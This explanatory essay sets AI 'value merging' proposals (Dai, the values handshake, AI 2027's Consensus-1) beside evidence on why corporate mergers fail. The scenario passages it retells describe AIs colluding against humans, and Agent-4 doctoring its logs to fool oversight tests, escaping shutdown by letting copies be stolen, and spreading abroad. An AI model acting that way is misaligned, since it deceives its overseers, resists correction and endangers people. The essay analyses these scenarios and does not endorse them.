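# What corporate merger failures say about AI systems merging their values

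## What would it mean for AI systems to merge, and why compare them with companies?

Value merging is a proposed way for AI systems to cooperate. Two or more systems with different goals would replace those goals with a compromise that all of them accept, and a single agent would then pursue it. The proposal concerns future systems that control their own resources and can bargain with each other. The nearest human practice is the company merger, in which two companies become one under a single ownership and management. People also commonly use "merger" for acquisitions, where one company buys the other.

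The comparison with companies goes back to an early statement of the idea, *trade or merge?*, a short message by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) to a mailing list on advanced AI. It begins with two corporations that want to cooperate for mutual gain. If they trade, they stay separate and deal with each other by contract. They then pay for bargaining and for enforcing agreements, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things that the other does not. Economists call these transaction costs. Merging removes some of them but adds agency costs, because a merged company has more people acting on behalf of someone else. Those people have their own goals, so the company must watch them or pay them to comply. The better option is the one with the smaller overhead.

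Dai then suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AIs in the same position. In his procedure, the AIs agree on a weighted average of their goals as a compromise and build a third AI that will try to optimise it. Each of the original AIs checks during construction that the new one will do so, and then both transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Dai expected this to work better than a company merger because the original AIs need to check only once, while agency costs continue for as long as a company exists. He also thought it easier to verify a machine under construction than to find out what source code an existing AI is running.

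### A small example

The goals in Dai's proposal are utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. Suppose system A's utility function gives one point per tree and system B's gives one point per well. An even chance of 30 trees or none is worth 15 points to A. Each system owns a plot of land. A's plot has room for 10 trees or 30 wells, and B's has room for 30 trees or 10 wells. Working alone, A gets 10 trees and B gets 10 wells. If they swapped plots, A would get 30 trees and B would get 30 wells.

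To swap plots, A and B have to agree on terms. A may not know how good B's soil is, and B has a reason to exaggerate. If B hands over its plot first, A might keep both. The resources they use for inspecting, haggling and guarding against cheating are transaction costs. They could end the haggling by putting both plots under one hired manager. But a manager who privately likes wells, or wants to avoid work, will drift from the instructions. That drift and the supervision needed to limit it are agency costs.

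Dai's third AI would be a manager with no private preferences. Its compromise utility function might be ½ × trees + ½ × wells. On A's plot it can plant 10 trees, worth 5 points, or dig 30 wells, worth 15, so it digs the wells. On B's plot trees score higher, so it plants trees. The result is 30 trees and 30 wells, which is as good as the swap and needs no contract.

The outcome depends heavily on the weights, though. If *w* is the weight on trees and 1 − *w* the weight on wells, the new AI digs wells on A's plot only when 30(1 − *w*) is greater than 10*w*, or when *w* is below 0.75. Above that, it plants trees on both plots, and B, which has given away everything it owned, gets no wells. Below 0.25, it digs wells on both plots, and A gets no trees. The two parents therefore still have to bargain, but they do so before the merger, when they fix the weights for good.

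The parents may also disagree about facts, such as how much rain to expect. Dai's fine print deals with this by having the merged AI combine their prior beliefs (the probabilities they start from) as well as their utility functions. Less than two months later, Dai (2008) reported a difficulty with his scheme in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He found that two rational AIs can be in a situation where they would not voluntarily merge into any AI that is itself rational by the standard definition.

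All of this assumes that an AI has a utility function to average. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system that improves itself will be driven to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. Dai was less sure. He had earlier argued against treating intelligence as purely optimisation, and he suggested only that an AI might first satisfy any goals that can't be expressed as a utility function and then optimise for the rest.

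### The values handshake and Consensus-1

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in a post called *The Hour I First Believed*. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, quotes the passage under the idea's now-common name, the "values handshake". In it, humans have built an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two met and went to war, either might lose and be destroyed. Even the winner would have spent resources on weapons, and might end up too weak to face a third party or find that the loser had wrecked everything while losing. And if both can predict who would win, they have little reason to fight.

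They could divide the universe, but Alexander thinks that superintelligences that trusted each other could do better by merging. Each would replace its own programming with that of a child superintelligence they had agreed on in advance. If both put the paperclip maker's chance of victory at 60%, the child would make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. It could use each resource for whatever it suits best, as with the two plots of land, without any need for trade. Outsiders who threatened the pair would face a single opponent.

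A 60–40 mix differs slightly from Dai's weighted average. An AI that values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4 will make only paperclips if a kilogram of metal makes the same number of either. To get the mix, the parent AIs would have to write the proportion into the goal, or make each additional paperclip count for less than the one before. *The Hour I First Believed* is a blog post published on April Fool's Day, which Issawiki's page on it notes left its author some plausible deniability, so it would be unfair to press it too hard on this distinction.

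The most detailed version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about an AI race between the United States and China, with two endings. In the darker ending, each country comes to depend on an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, Agent-5 in America and DeepCent-2 in China. The two AIs' goals differ, but in 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029 the two governments, on the AIs' advice, sign a treaty to end their arms build-up. Under the treaty, the AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose official goal is for both nations to flourish, and both countries replace the old systems with it under international monitoring. Consensus-1's actual goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. It has no rival left, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

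The web edition of *AI 2027* explains why either side would dare to start replacing its AI with a successor bound by a treaty. It argues that designing the successor is impossible today but becomes easy once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence to a written document, because a treaty is also a written document. The replacement itself is harder, and both sides have to check that it is really happening. Suppose that one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete. It must then fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side can hide a few datacentres, but once most of its machines run the new AI, that AI will hunt for the hidden ones. Each step of the handover therefore makes cheating more dangerous, so the two sides need no goodwill towards each other.

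The mechanism is ingenious, but it comes from a fictional scenario. AI 2027 is a considered guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes its own forecasts as much less grounded after 2026, and the deal takes place three years after that. The scenario is also hard to square with a simple weighted sum of values, because Agent-4, the system whose interests Agent-5 serves, has many conflicting drives and cannot tell which of them are its real goals. Agent-4 puts the question off by building Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 therefore agrees to the compromise, Consensus-1, on behalf of a system that never worked out what it wanted.

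### Three forms of value merging

Writers use the word "merge" for at least three arrangements, and they would not all fail for the same reasons.

In the first, a successor replaces both parents. This is Dai's main proposal and the plan for Consensus-1. It works only if the parents can check the new system and neither can exploit the handover partway through.

In the second form, the parents remain separate, keep their own assets, and rewrite their own goals to match the agreed compromise. Dai introduced this form for minds that cannot combine into one but can modify themselves. Each party has to prove that it really made the change. Dai proposed using a trusted third party, but saw that the process might stop early because no third party would be left once only two blocs remained. The values handshake is close to this form, but it also resembles the first because both AIs adopt the code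 of a new child.

In the third, the parents survive as parts of a joint organisation. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to *AI 2027* from the AI Futures Project, gives an example. Agent-4 expects its American developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy meets the local AI, Deep-1, and the two enter into "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", forming a new entity made up of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, spread throughout the Chinese company's work. Both keep their own goals, and each would turn on the other as soon as it could seize power alone. Later they bring in a third AI, Elara-3, and agree on shares of outer space: 50% for the Chinese AI, 25% for Agent-4, and 25% for Elara-3 to look after for America and its allies. To enforce the bargain, the three design another Consensus-1. Unlike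 its namesake, this one arbitrates between parties who keep their own goals and shares.

An ordinary company merger is most like the joint organisation, because the staff of both companies come with it and bring their habits, loyalties and ambitions. No board of directors has ever been able to build a new workforce from nothing around an agreed goal, inspect it, and then hand the company over to it.

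These examples are not independent. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others, and the sequel's author says he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings had run into problems. He says he does not know whether this reflects a feature of reality or his own lack of imagination.

### Why it bears on risk

If several powerful AIs want different things, people might hope to play them off against each other by having one inspect, report or obstruct another. That hope weakens if the AIs can merge, because two systems that would both gain from a compromise at human expense have a reason to stop being rivals. Humanity might well be the third party facing the "unified front" after a values handshake.

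In the AI Futures Project scenario, the American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other for hidden goals, and officials isolate the copies used in the tests to prevent collusion. Elara-3, which is on the humans' side, becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. Shutdown orders follow, but Agent-4 has already spread copies of itself abroad, and by December Elara-3 and Agent-4 are negotiating over how to divide the universe. Elara-3 tells the White House about the negotiations and advises that a settlement is better than a war. It betrays no one, but the other two parties still get three-quarters of space.

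A forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests two further consequences. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines, much as retired people live in a country that others run, if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property. Machines that can merge their utility functions don't need law among themselves, so they would lose that reason to keep the law that protects humans. The other consequence concerns safety research. An AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, so if merging is a large competitive advantage, the safer AI would miss out on it.

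Merging would, however, spare the world a war between superintelligences, and the possible losses listed in the description of the handshake would be bad for bystanders. Whether the compromise is good for humans depends on whether any of the merging systems gives weight to them.

### The puzzle

Company mergers have a reputation for failing, though the failure rate depends a good deal on how failure is measured. This is odd because the two sides have so much in common. Both consist of people who mostly share a language and a legal system, and both want to make money. Two companies in the same trade differ far less than an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make thumbtacks. If organisations that similar combine badly, one might conclude that combining complex agents is hard in itself, and that AIs with very different goals would do worse.

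The same record also supports nearly the opposite reading. Company mergers may fail because managers cannot read one another's thoughts, rewrite what their employees want, or prove that a promise is sincere. If so, the failures are weak evidence about machines that can do these things.

Dai's argument leans towards the second reading. He starts from the costs of a corporate merger and claims that AIs would avoid the lasting one, agency costs. The causes of merger failure therefore matter more than the rate. If corporate mergers fail mainly because of agency costs, their record is no objection to his proposal. But if they fail because buyers misjudge what they are buying, or because nobody can say in advance what the combined company's goals should be, then two AIs trying to agree on weights may have the same trouble.

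## How often do company mergers fail, and by what measure?

The usual figure for merger failure is about 70%. In Chicago Booth's *Forget What You've Read*, the finance professor Steven Kaplan illustrates how it spread with a claim on CNN's website that mergers fail more often than marriages. CNN cited a 2004 study by the consultancy Bain & Company, which found that 70% of mergers had not increased shareholder value. Kaplan disagrees with the popular view and thinks most mergers create value. A study of a very large sample, twenty years after Bain's, nonetheless found a failure rate of 70–75%.

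Much of this disagreement comes from the word "failure". Someone who says that a merger failed may mean any of four things:

- The buyer's shareholders lost money.
- The shareholders of the buyer and the target, taken together, lost money.
- The buyer later sold the business or split it off again.
- The combined business is less productive than the two companies would have been apart.

A merger can fail in one of these ways and succeed in the others. The productivity of the combined business matters most for a comparison with AI systems, because it shows whether two organisations work well as one. It is also the hardest to measure, since nobody can observe how the two companies would have done apart.

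### The 70–75% figure

In *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here's why 70-75% fail* (2024), accounting professors Baruch Lev and Feng Gu report on mergers and acquisitions (M&A) around the world. They say that most of these deals did not achieve their stated aims of faster sales growth, lower costs or a steady share price for the buyer, and that the failure rate has risen over time.

Martin Fridson's review of their book in CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2024) says they define failure using sales and gross margins after the acquisition, the performance of the shares, and write-offs of goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays above the fair value of the target's identifiable assets minus its debts. The buyer records it as an asset and has to write some of it off if the business later turns out to be worth less.

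Investors have good reason to care about these measures, but they don't isolate the effect of the merger. Lev and Gu say that chief executives often seek a big acquisition when sales are slowing or the company is losing market share. Such a company might well have had poor sales growth without the merger. The measures can also conflict, since a merged company that closes its weakest shops may raise its margins while its sales fall. A write-off may show only that the buyer paid too much for a business that runs well.

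Fridson points out that the 70–75% failure rate for acquisitions is twice the 36% that Wrike, a project-management software company, reports for companies' internal projects. The comparison isn't useful, because acquisitions can fail by tests that don't apply to internal projects, such as whether the buyer paid too much for the company or had to write off goodwill.

### Who gains when the buyer loses

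Kaplan is sceptical of accounting measures because it is nearly impossible to say what would have happened without the merger. He prefers changes in share prices around the day of the announcement, which reflect what investors expect the deal to be worth. Researchers subtract the change they would have expected given the movement of the whole market, and call the remainder the abnormal return.

He also thinks financial reporters notice the fall in the buyer's share price and overlook the rise in the target's. In his example, companies A and B are worth $10 billion each. Buying B would give A cost savings worth $2 billion, and A agrees to pay $15 billion.

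| | Value before | Value after the announcement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (buyer) | $10 billion | $7 billion | −$3 billion |
| Company B (target) | $10 billion | $15 billion | +$5 billion |
| Both together | $20 billion | $22 billion | +$2 billion |

A is paying $15 billion for something worth $12 billion, so its shareholders lose $3 billion. But the two companies are worth $2 billion more together than apart, and this extra value is the synergy. The price only affects how that value is split between the two sets of shareholders. If A had paid $11 billion, each side would have gained $1 billion, and the merged company would have had the same factories, staff and savings.

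Kaplan wrote that the combined return, the change in the joint value of buyer and target, was positive for the average acquisition and had been for thirty years. After the acquisition, the buyer's shares tend to rise further if it paid in cash and to drift down if it paid with its own shares. Kaplan doesn't think the downward drift proves that the merger was bad. Managers who thought their shares were undervalued would not want to pay with them, so an offer to pay in shares suggests that the buyer was already overvalued.

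Mergers can destroy value in total even when the average return is positive, because losses on a few very large deals can exceed the gains on all the others. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003) examined 4,136 acquisitions from 1998 through 2001. The buyers' average abnormal return was 0.69%, yet their shareholders lost $240 billion in total, because 87 deals lost $397 billion while the rest gained $157 billion. Among acquisitions of publicly traded companies, gains to the targets' shareholders did not offset the buyers' losses. The combined value of buyers and targets fell by $134 billion, whereas it had risen by $12 billion in the 1980s.

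But the losses on those 87 deals are too large for overpayment alone to explain. On average, the buyers' shareholders lost $2.31 for every dollar the buyer spent. A company that pays a dollar for something worthless loses only a dollar, so investors must also have lowered their estimate of the buyer's existing business. They may have expected the merger to damage it. Moeller and his co-authors think part of the loss probably occurred because the announcement led investors to conclude that the buyer had been overvalued all along. That part would not be evidence of how well the two companies would work together.

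### How well investors judge a deal

Announcement returns are useful only if investors can tell good deals from bad ones within a few days. Kaplan argues that they can, citing *The Success of Acquisitions* (1990), his study with Michael Weisbach of large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982. Announcement returns were much lower for businesses that buyers later sold at a loss than for those they kept or sold at a gain.

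In a more recent and less encouraging study, *Can Deal Failure Be Predicted?*, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2018) compared announcement returns with later write-downs of goodwill. They used the notes to companies' annual reports to link each write-down to a particular acquisition, and found 405 deals with a large write-down and 1,553 without. By this measure, about 21% of deals failed, and the average write-down was 45% of the purchase price.

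Investors mostly did not foresee these write-downs. More than half of the deals that led to one had raised the buyer's share price at announcement. An announcement return one percentage point lower was associated with only a slightly higher chance of a write-down, up from 20.68% to 20.95%. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen also ranked the deals by the risk implied by that return. The 30% of deals that looked safest contained 29% of the later write-downs, and the 30% that looked riskiest contained 35%. Random guessing would put 30% in each group. A model that used only basic characteristics of the deal and the buyer did better, with 17% of the write-downs in its safest group and 46% in its riskiest.

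These tests mostly use the buyer's return, while Kaplan's argument rests on the combined return. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen also checked the combined return, for deals with publicly traded targets, and found that it had little relation to write-downs.

The conflict with Kaplan's earlier work may arise partly because the studies cover different deals. He and Weisbach looked at large acquisitions, and Bhattacharya and Jacobsen found that announcement returns predict write-downs better when the deal or the buyer is large or the target is publicly traded. Goodwill is also an imperfect test of success because managers have some discretion over when to write it down and by how much, and accounting rules do not let them write it up when an acquisition goes better than expected.

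In a later paper, *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) compared announcement returns with a wider set of outcomes and found no correlation. They think news about the buyer itself outweighs any information about the deal in the share price, and conclude that the measure is unreliable. If they are right, the problem is widespread. Ben-David, writing about a newer version of the paper, says that more than 92% of merger studies in the top finance journals use announcement returns to judge the quality of deals.

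This weakens Kaplan's case but doesn't refute it, because his claim is about the average merger, and investors could misjudge most individual deals while being about right on average. If buyers' share prices fall partly because investors doubt the buyers themselves, the average announcement return would even understate the value of the mergers. Checking whether investors are right on average requires some idea of how the buyers would have done without the deal.

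*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) studied takeover contests in which at least two companies bid for the same target, and used the losing bidders to estimate what would have happened to the winners if they had lost. The American sample has 112 winners and 121 losers. The two groups' shares moved closely together for three years before the contest. Over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did worse than the losers' by 24%. In a less reliable international sample, the gap was 14%.

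Announcement returns did not show this. The winners' were slightly negative, but not by enough to rule out chance. Standard measures of long-run performance also missed the problem, because they compare a buyer with the market or with companies of a similar type, and the winners seemed to do no worse than expected against those benchmarks. Malmendier and her co-authors also found no sign that cash deals turn out better, although Kaplan's account suggests they should. In their sample, cash deals did worse than share deals, though the difference could be due to chance.

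This is good evidence that investors can be wrong on average about what a merger will do for the buyer. But most acquisitions do not involve a public contest, and a bidding war can easily lead the winner to overpay. The study also leaves out the target's shareholders, who received the high price. It shows that the winning bidders would have been better off losing, which could be true even if the merged companies worked well.

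### Deals that come apart

Later sales of acquired companies provide evidence that does not depend on how investors judged the deals at the time. Kaplan and Weisbach found that buyers in their sample had sold almost 44% of the companies they acquired by the end of 1989. A sale does not always mean the acquisition failed, because a buyer can improve a business and sell it for more than it paid. Among the sales whose results they could judge from the price, the accounts and press reports, Kaplan and Weisbach classed only 34% to 50% as unsuccessful.

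A larger study by the finance researchers Henrik Cronqvist and Désirée-Jessica Pély, described in *M&A Breakups* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), gives a similar rate. It covers 1,365 acquisitions made between 1983 and 2010 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The researchers included only deals in which the buyer ended up with the whole target and paid at least 5% of its own market value, and they left out heavily regulated industries. They traced each target by hand through news reports, databases and company websites. They counted a deal as broken up if the buyer sold the target, turned it into a separate company or gave up majority ownership. They also counted it if another company bought the buyer and then disposed of the target.

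By this definition, 46% of the deals broke up, on average ten years after the acquisition. That average leaves out the deals that had not broken up, which were more than half, so it does not mean that a typical merger lasts ten years.

In a later article, *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Cronqvist and Pély report that 71% of the deals from the 1980s broke up, compared with 45% of those from the 1990s and 28% of those from the 2000s. They suggest that buyers may have become better at investigating their targets, or that fewer chief executives are now willing to admit a mistake. The first explanation fits poorly with Lev and Gu's finding that failure is becoming more common.

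Later deals have also had less time to break up, which could explain some of the decline. For a rough estimate, suppose that Cronqvist and Pély followed the deals until 2020, and that every surviving merger has the same chance of ending each year. For 71% of the 1980s deals to have ended by then, that chance would have to be about 3.6% a year. At that rate, about 60% of the 1990s deals and 42% of the 2000s deals would also have ended. The reported figures are lower, at 45% and 28%, so the difference in time would explain a large part of the decline but not all of it.

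If the tracing stopped earlier, in 2010, the same method predicts 54% for the 1990s and 23% for the 2000s, which would leave little sign of improvement. The method also makes the crude assumption that the yearly chance is constant. The three percentages are therefore poor evidence that companies have become better at merging.

It is also unclear how many of the breakups were failures. In 2020, Cronqvist and Pély wrote that up to 77% of them represented a failure to build a lasting relationship. In the later article, they compare the sale price with the original purchase price, adjusted for inflation or for the return on the stock market, and say that 43% to 58% of the sales did not create shareholder value. This second standard is easier to interpret. Since 46% of the deals broke up, it implies that 20% to 27% of all the acquisitions ended in a financially disappointing sale. That is far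 below 70%, although it leaves out bad mergers that the buyer never undid.

Quite a few merger failures are probably hidden. Cronqvist and Pély found that the likelihood of a sale rises from 3.6% to 14% when a new chief executive takes over, so a merger's survival depends partly on whether the person who arranged it is still in charge. Buyers can also hide a failure by selling the weak business with a stronger one. In 2008, Ford sold its struggling Jaguar brand together with the more desirable Land Rover, for a fraction of what the two had cost.

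A merger can end badly even when the companies were a good match. Unilever bought the diet brand SlimFast for $2.3 billion in 2000, which seemed sensible at the time. Consumers then turned to low-carbohydrate diets and whole foods, and Unilever sold the brand in 2014 for much less than it had paid. SlimFast might have had the same trouble as an independent company. Cronqvist and Pély name cultural differences and shocks like this change in tastes as the main causes of breakups.

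### Productivity before and after

A few researchers have studied operations inside the merged businesses. Blonigen and Pierce (2016), in *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency*, used confidential census data on American manufacturing plants for 1997, 2002 and 2007. They compared the change in plants' productivity after another manufacturer bought them with the change over the same period in plants that had not been bought.

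Buyers don't choose plants at random, so the comparison could mislead if they tend to pick plants that are already improving or declining. Blonigen and Pierce therefore used several comparison groups: plants with similar characteristics, plants whose announced sale was later called off, and plants that were acquired a few years later. The results were much the same with each.

On average, they found no statistically significant effect on productivity, though there was some evidence of higher productivity when the two companies came from different industries. Less productive plants were no more likely to close after a merger, and there was no sign of savings on staff outside the factories, such as accountants and marketers.

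The markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit, did rise. The increase ranged from 15% to more than 50% of the average markup in the sample, and it was largest when the merging companies were in the same industry. This complicates the argument from combined returns, because a merger that lets a company charge its customers more will raise the joint value of buyer and target even if the company becomes no more productive. Kaplan says that investors tend to prefer mergers that cut costs to mergers that build market power, so higher prices are probably not the whole explanation for positive combined returns, but they could still be a substantial part of it.

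Higher prices can also distort measures of productivity. Many studies measure a plant's output by its revenue, so a price rise looks like an efficiency gain. *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability* (Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues, 2015) avoids this by using unusually good records from the Japanese cotton spinning industry of a century ago. The records cover how much raw cotton each mill used, how much yarn it produced, how many people worked there and how many days it ran. Between 1898 and 1920, the industry had 73 acquisitions involving 95 plants.

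While they were running, the acquired mills turned cotton into yarn about as well as the buyers' own mills, and they had newer machines. But they stood idle more often and had more yarn that was unsold or that customers had not paid for. After the acquisitions, the less profitable mills ran closer to capacity and had less of this yarn, and both their productivity and their profitability rose. Braguinsky and colleagues found little evidence that higher prices were responsible. Their data best fit the explanation that the buyers were better at coping with uncertain demand. When business was slow, for example, the big trading houses often bought only from producers with whom they had long-standing relationships.

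Modern power plants show a similar pattern. Demirer and Karaduman (2024), in *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, found that plants became 2% more efficient on average, starting about five months after an acquisition. The gain was 5% when the plant's direct owner changed, but there was no significant gain when only the parent company changed. Their evidence suggests that productive companies buy badly run plants and raise them to the standard of their existing plants.

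These studies are compatible. Blonigen and Pierce report an average across American manufacturing, which is consistent with gains in some industries. The other two studies cover industries where the product is fairly uniform and a capable owner can apply the same methods at many sites.

### Overpaying and working badly together

Losses to the buyer's shareholders are weak evidence about whether two organisations can work as one. They may show only that the buyer paid too much, as in Kaplan's example, where the buyer's shareholders lose $3 billion on a merger that works exactly as intended. Similarly, if two AIs merged their values and one accepted too low a weight for its own goals, that AI would have made a poor bargain, but the merged agent could still be very good at pursuing the compromise.

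The 70–75% figure is not much better for this purpose because it includes the buyer's share price and write-offs of goodwill, both of which depend on what the buyer paid. Its measures of sales and margins can also look bad for reasons unrelated to the merger. The purchase price cancels out in combined returns, but these reflect what investors expected, and they mix efficiency with market power and doubts about the buyer. Breakups show how long mergers last, but a company may sell a successful business or keep a failed one.

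The best available measure is productivity compared with that of similar unmerged businesses, although it too can miss effects such as a company becoming worse at inventing new products. Evidence from American factories suggests that the average merger neither damages nor improves productivity. This is disappointing for managers who promised synergies, but it is much less alarming than a 70% failure rate and gives little support to the idea that combining two complex organisations usually wrecks them.

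However, the productivity gains in cotton mills and power plants have only limited relevance to value merging. They came mostly from takeovers in which a better-run company imposed its own methods on the business it bought, whereas value merging is supposed to be a compromise between the parties.

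## What does a clash of cultures do to a merged company?

When neither company in a merger gives way to the other, their two ways of working have to fit together, and people often blame the resulting trouble on a clash of cultures. "Culture" here covers at least three things. Codes and habits are the shorthand and routines that let colleagues work together without explaining everything. Shared beliefs are views about what works, such as whether customers care more about price or quality. Shared values are what people want and think is right, such as how much loyalty a company owes its staff.

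Two companies with different codes will misunderstand each other even if they agree about everything. If their beliefs differ, they may understand each other and want the same result but disagree about how to get it. Only a difference in values is a disagreement about goals, which is the kind of disagreement that merging values is supposed to settle.

### Codes

The best evidence about codes comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) set up miniature companies, gave each one time to develop a private language, and then merged them.

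Each of their 11 sessions had four students in two pairs, with each pair standing for a company. Everyone had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenter showed one member of the pair, the "manager", eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager had to describe them so that the other member, the "employee", could pick the same eight in the same order. The two swapped roles every round. Each earned a dollar minus a third of a cent for each second the task took, so a pair that finished in 50 seconds earned 83 cents apiece.

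The offices were similar, so the first descriptions were long. One pair began by describing a picture's three people, their ties and hair, and the graphs on their computer screens. After several rounds, they just called it "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor of that name who taught them both.

After 20 rounds, one pair, chosen at random, took over the other. One member of the acquiring pair became the permanent manager, the other stayed on as an employee, and one person from the acquired pair joined them as a second employee. The fourth student left the experiment. For ten more rounds, the manager described the pictures to both employees at once.

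| Stage | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 seconds |

All 11 groups slowed down after the merger. In the first round, the newcomers averaged 146 seconds. The employees who already knew the manager's code averaged 114 seconds, more than twice as long as before, because they had to sit through explanations meant for the newcomers. By the fourth round, both sets of employees were equally fast.

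Weber and Camerer also ran five sessions in which groups of three worked together from the start, and these groups learned as quickly as the pairs. Their employees had to share the manager's attention too, so neither that nor the extra listener explains the merged groups' loss. Conflicting goals don't explain it either, because after the merger each employee's pay depended on their own time and the manager's on the average of the two, so nobody gained from anyone else's delay. A merger can therefore lose output even when everyone in it wants the same thing, and two AI systems that agreed on how to weight every value could have the same trouble if neither could understand the other's shorthand.

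Most of the loss was temporary, though. Even in their first round together, the merged groups were much faster than beginners. They also needed only three people to do the work of four, so Weber and Camerer calculated that, with the same fixed wage for everyone, the merged groups would match the old pairs' efficiency at 69 seconds a round. They beat that time from the sixth round on. They never quite got back to the pairs' original speed, but they had only ten rounds.

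It is hard to say how large this loss would be in a real company. Weber and Camerer expect it to be larger, because a real culture is much richer than a set of names for pictures. But real companies have months to prepare, and can hold meetings and write manuals. A couple of the students asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began, which would have been sensible.

### Who expected the trouble, and whom they blamed

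Before any of the students knew who would be in the merged group, they all used complete records of how both pairs had done to guess its average time over the ten rounds. The average guess was 69 seconds, and the actual average was 86. Of the 43 guesses that Weber and Camerer counted, 33 were too optimistic. By coincidence, 69 seconds is also the time at which the merger would have paid for itself in saved wages, so the typical student expected it to break even. It did not break even over the ten rounds.

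When the work went badly, the students tended to blame each other. One group called a picture "coffee mugs", while the other called it "cupboard in back". A manager and a new employee spent nearly a minute on it. When the employee asked whether it showed a cupboard, the manager, by now annoyed, told her to just look for the mugs.

The students also rated one another's ability at the task on a nine-point scale. The acquired employees gave their old partners an average of 6.7 and their new managers 4.8. Employees who had stayed with their manager gave the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. The managers also gave newcomers lower marks, though with only 11 sessions that difference could be due to chance. Both the managers and the employees who had stayed with them marked the newcomer lower even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job.

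In a real merger, somebody has decided it is a good idea. Feiler and Camerer (2010), in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, included that choice in a laboratory experiment. Participants again developed codes for pictures, but then they bid the extra payment they would want to join a merged group. The two who asked for the least joined.

Participants in this experiment judged the cost of merging fairly accurately on average, but those who ended up in the merged group had underestimated it. This can happen without any general bias. Suppose that merging costs each person $3, and that four people guess $1, $2, $4 and $5. Their average guess is right, but if the two with the lowest guesses join, the merged group expected an average cost of $1.50. Feiler and Camerer call this an "organizational winner's curse".

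The same selection effect probably applies to companies. Even if executives judged cultural trouble well on average, those who went ahead with mergers would tend to be those who underestimated it. The poor performance of companies that win bidding wars fits this explanation, but overpaying could also account for it.

### Beliefs about what works

People who speak the same language and share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. The economist Eric Van den Steen developed a theory of this kind of disagreement in *Culture Clash*. He treats corporate culture as shared beliefs and values and works out what happens when companies with different cultures merge.

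Shared beliefs matter even when people have the same goal. Suppose a manager and an engineer at a maker of washing machines both want the company to make money, but the manager is 80% sure that a cheaper model will sell best and the engineer is 80% sure that a quieter one will. Only one of them can be right. If the manager leaves the choice to the engineer, he will choose the quiet model, which she thinks has a 20% chance of being the right one. So she makes the decision and checks that he carries it out. The engineer now has to work on a product he expects to fail, and has little reason to stay late for it. He may spend some of his time trying to get the decision reversed. If he had agreed with the manager from the start, she could have left the choice to him.

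Van den Steen finds that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring, greater satisfaction and more effort in carrying out decisions. People who share beliefs also coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time lobbying their superiors, but they experiment less and collect less information. In the example, a manager and engineer who both favoured the cheap model would see little point in testing the quiet one on customers. If they disagreed, each would expect a test to prove the other wrong, so they might well run one.

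If two companies are each united in their beliefs but differ from each other, the merged company is less united, and all these effects reverse. Managers delegate less and watch more, staff become less satisfied and work less hard, and decisions take longer. The merged company should also run more experiments and gather more information. Van den Steen deduces these effects from a model and offers them as a way to test it. They imply that a clash of beliefs does some good as well as harm, which stories about culture clash usually leave out.

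A clash of cultures may do a merged company more good than harm in a changing market. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company Culture Too Strong* reports a compatible conclusion from a separate model, in which a strong common culture helps when the economic environment is stable and the existing way of doing things works well.

The disagreement should also fade. Van den Steen, in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, gives two reasons why members of an organisation come to think alike. People prefer to work with others who share their assumptions, whom they trust to make the right decisions. And people who learn from the same experience end up with similar views. After a merger, the preference for like-minded colleagues might take effect mainly through resignations, which could be expensive if good employees leave.

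This theory complicates Dai's account, which attributes agency costs to conflicting goals. In the washing-machine example, the company has to supervise an unmotivated engineer even though the engineer and the manager want exactly the same thing. An outsider would struggle to tell this from a conflict of interest, so some apparent agency costs in merged companies may come from honest disagreement about facts.

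### Values

Evidence about values comes mostly from large samples of deals, and nearly all of it is indirect. In *Lost in translation?*, Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi (2015) studied mergers around the world using three dimensions of national culture: trust, hierarchy and individualism. Cross-border mergers were less common between countries that were further apart culturally. Those that did happen tended to have lower combined returns when the two countries differed more in trust or individualism.

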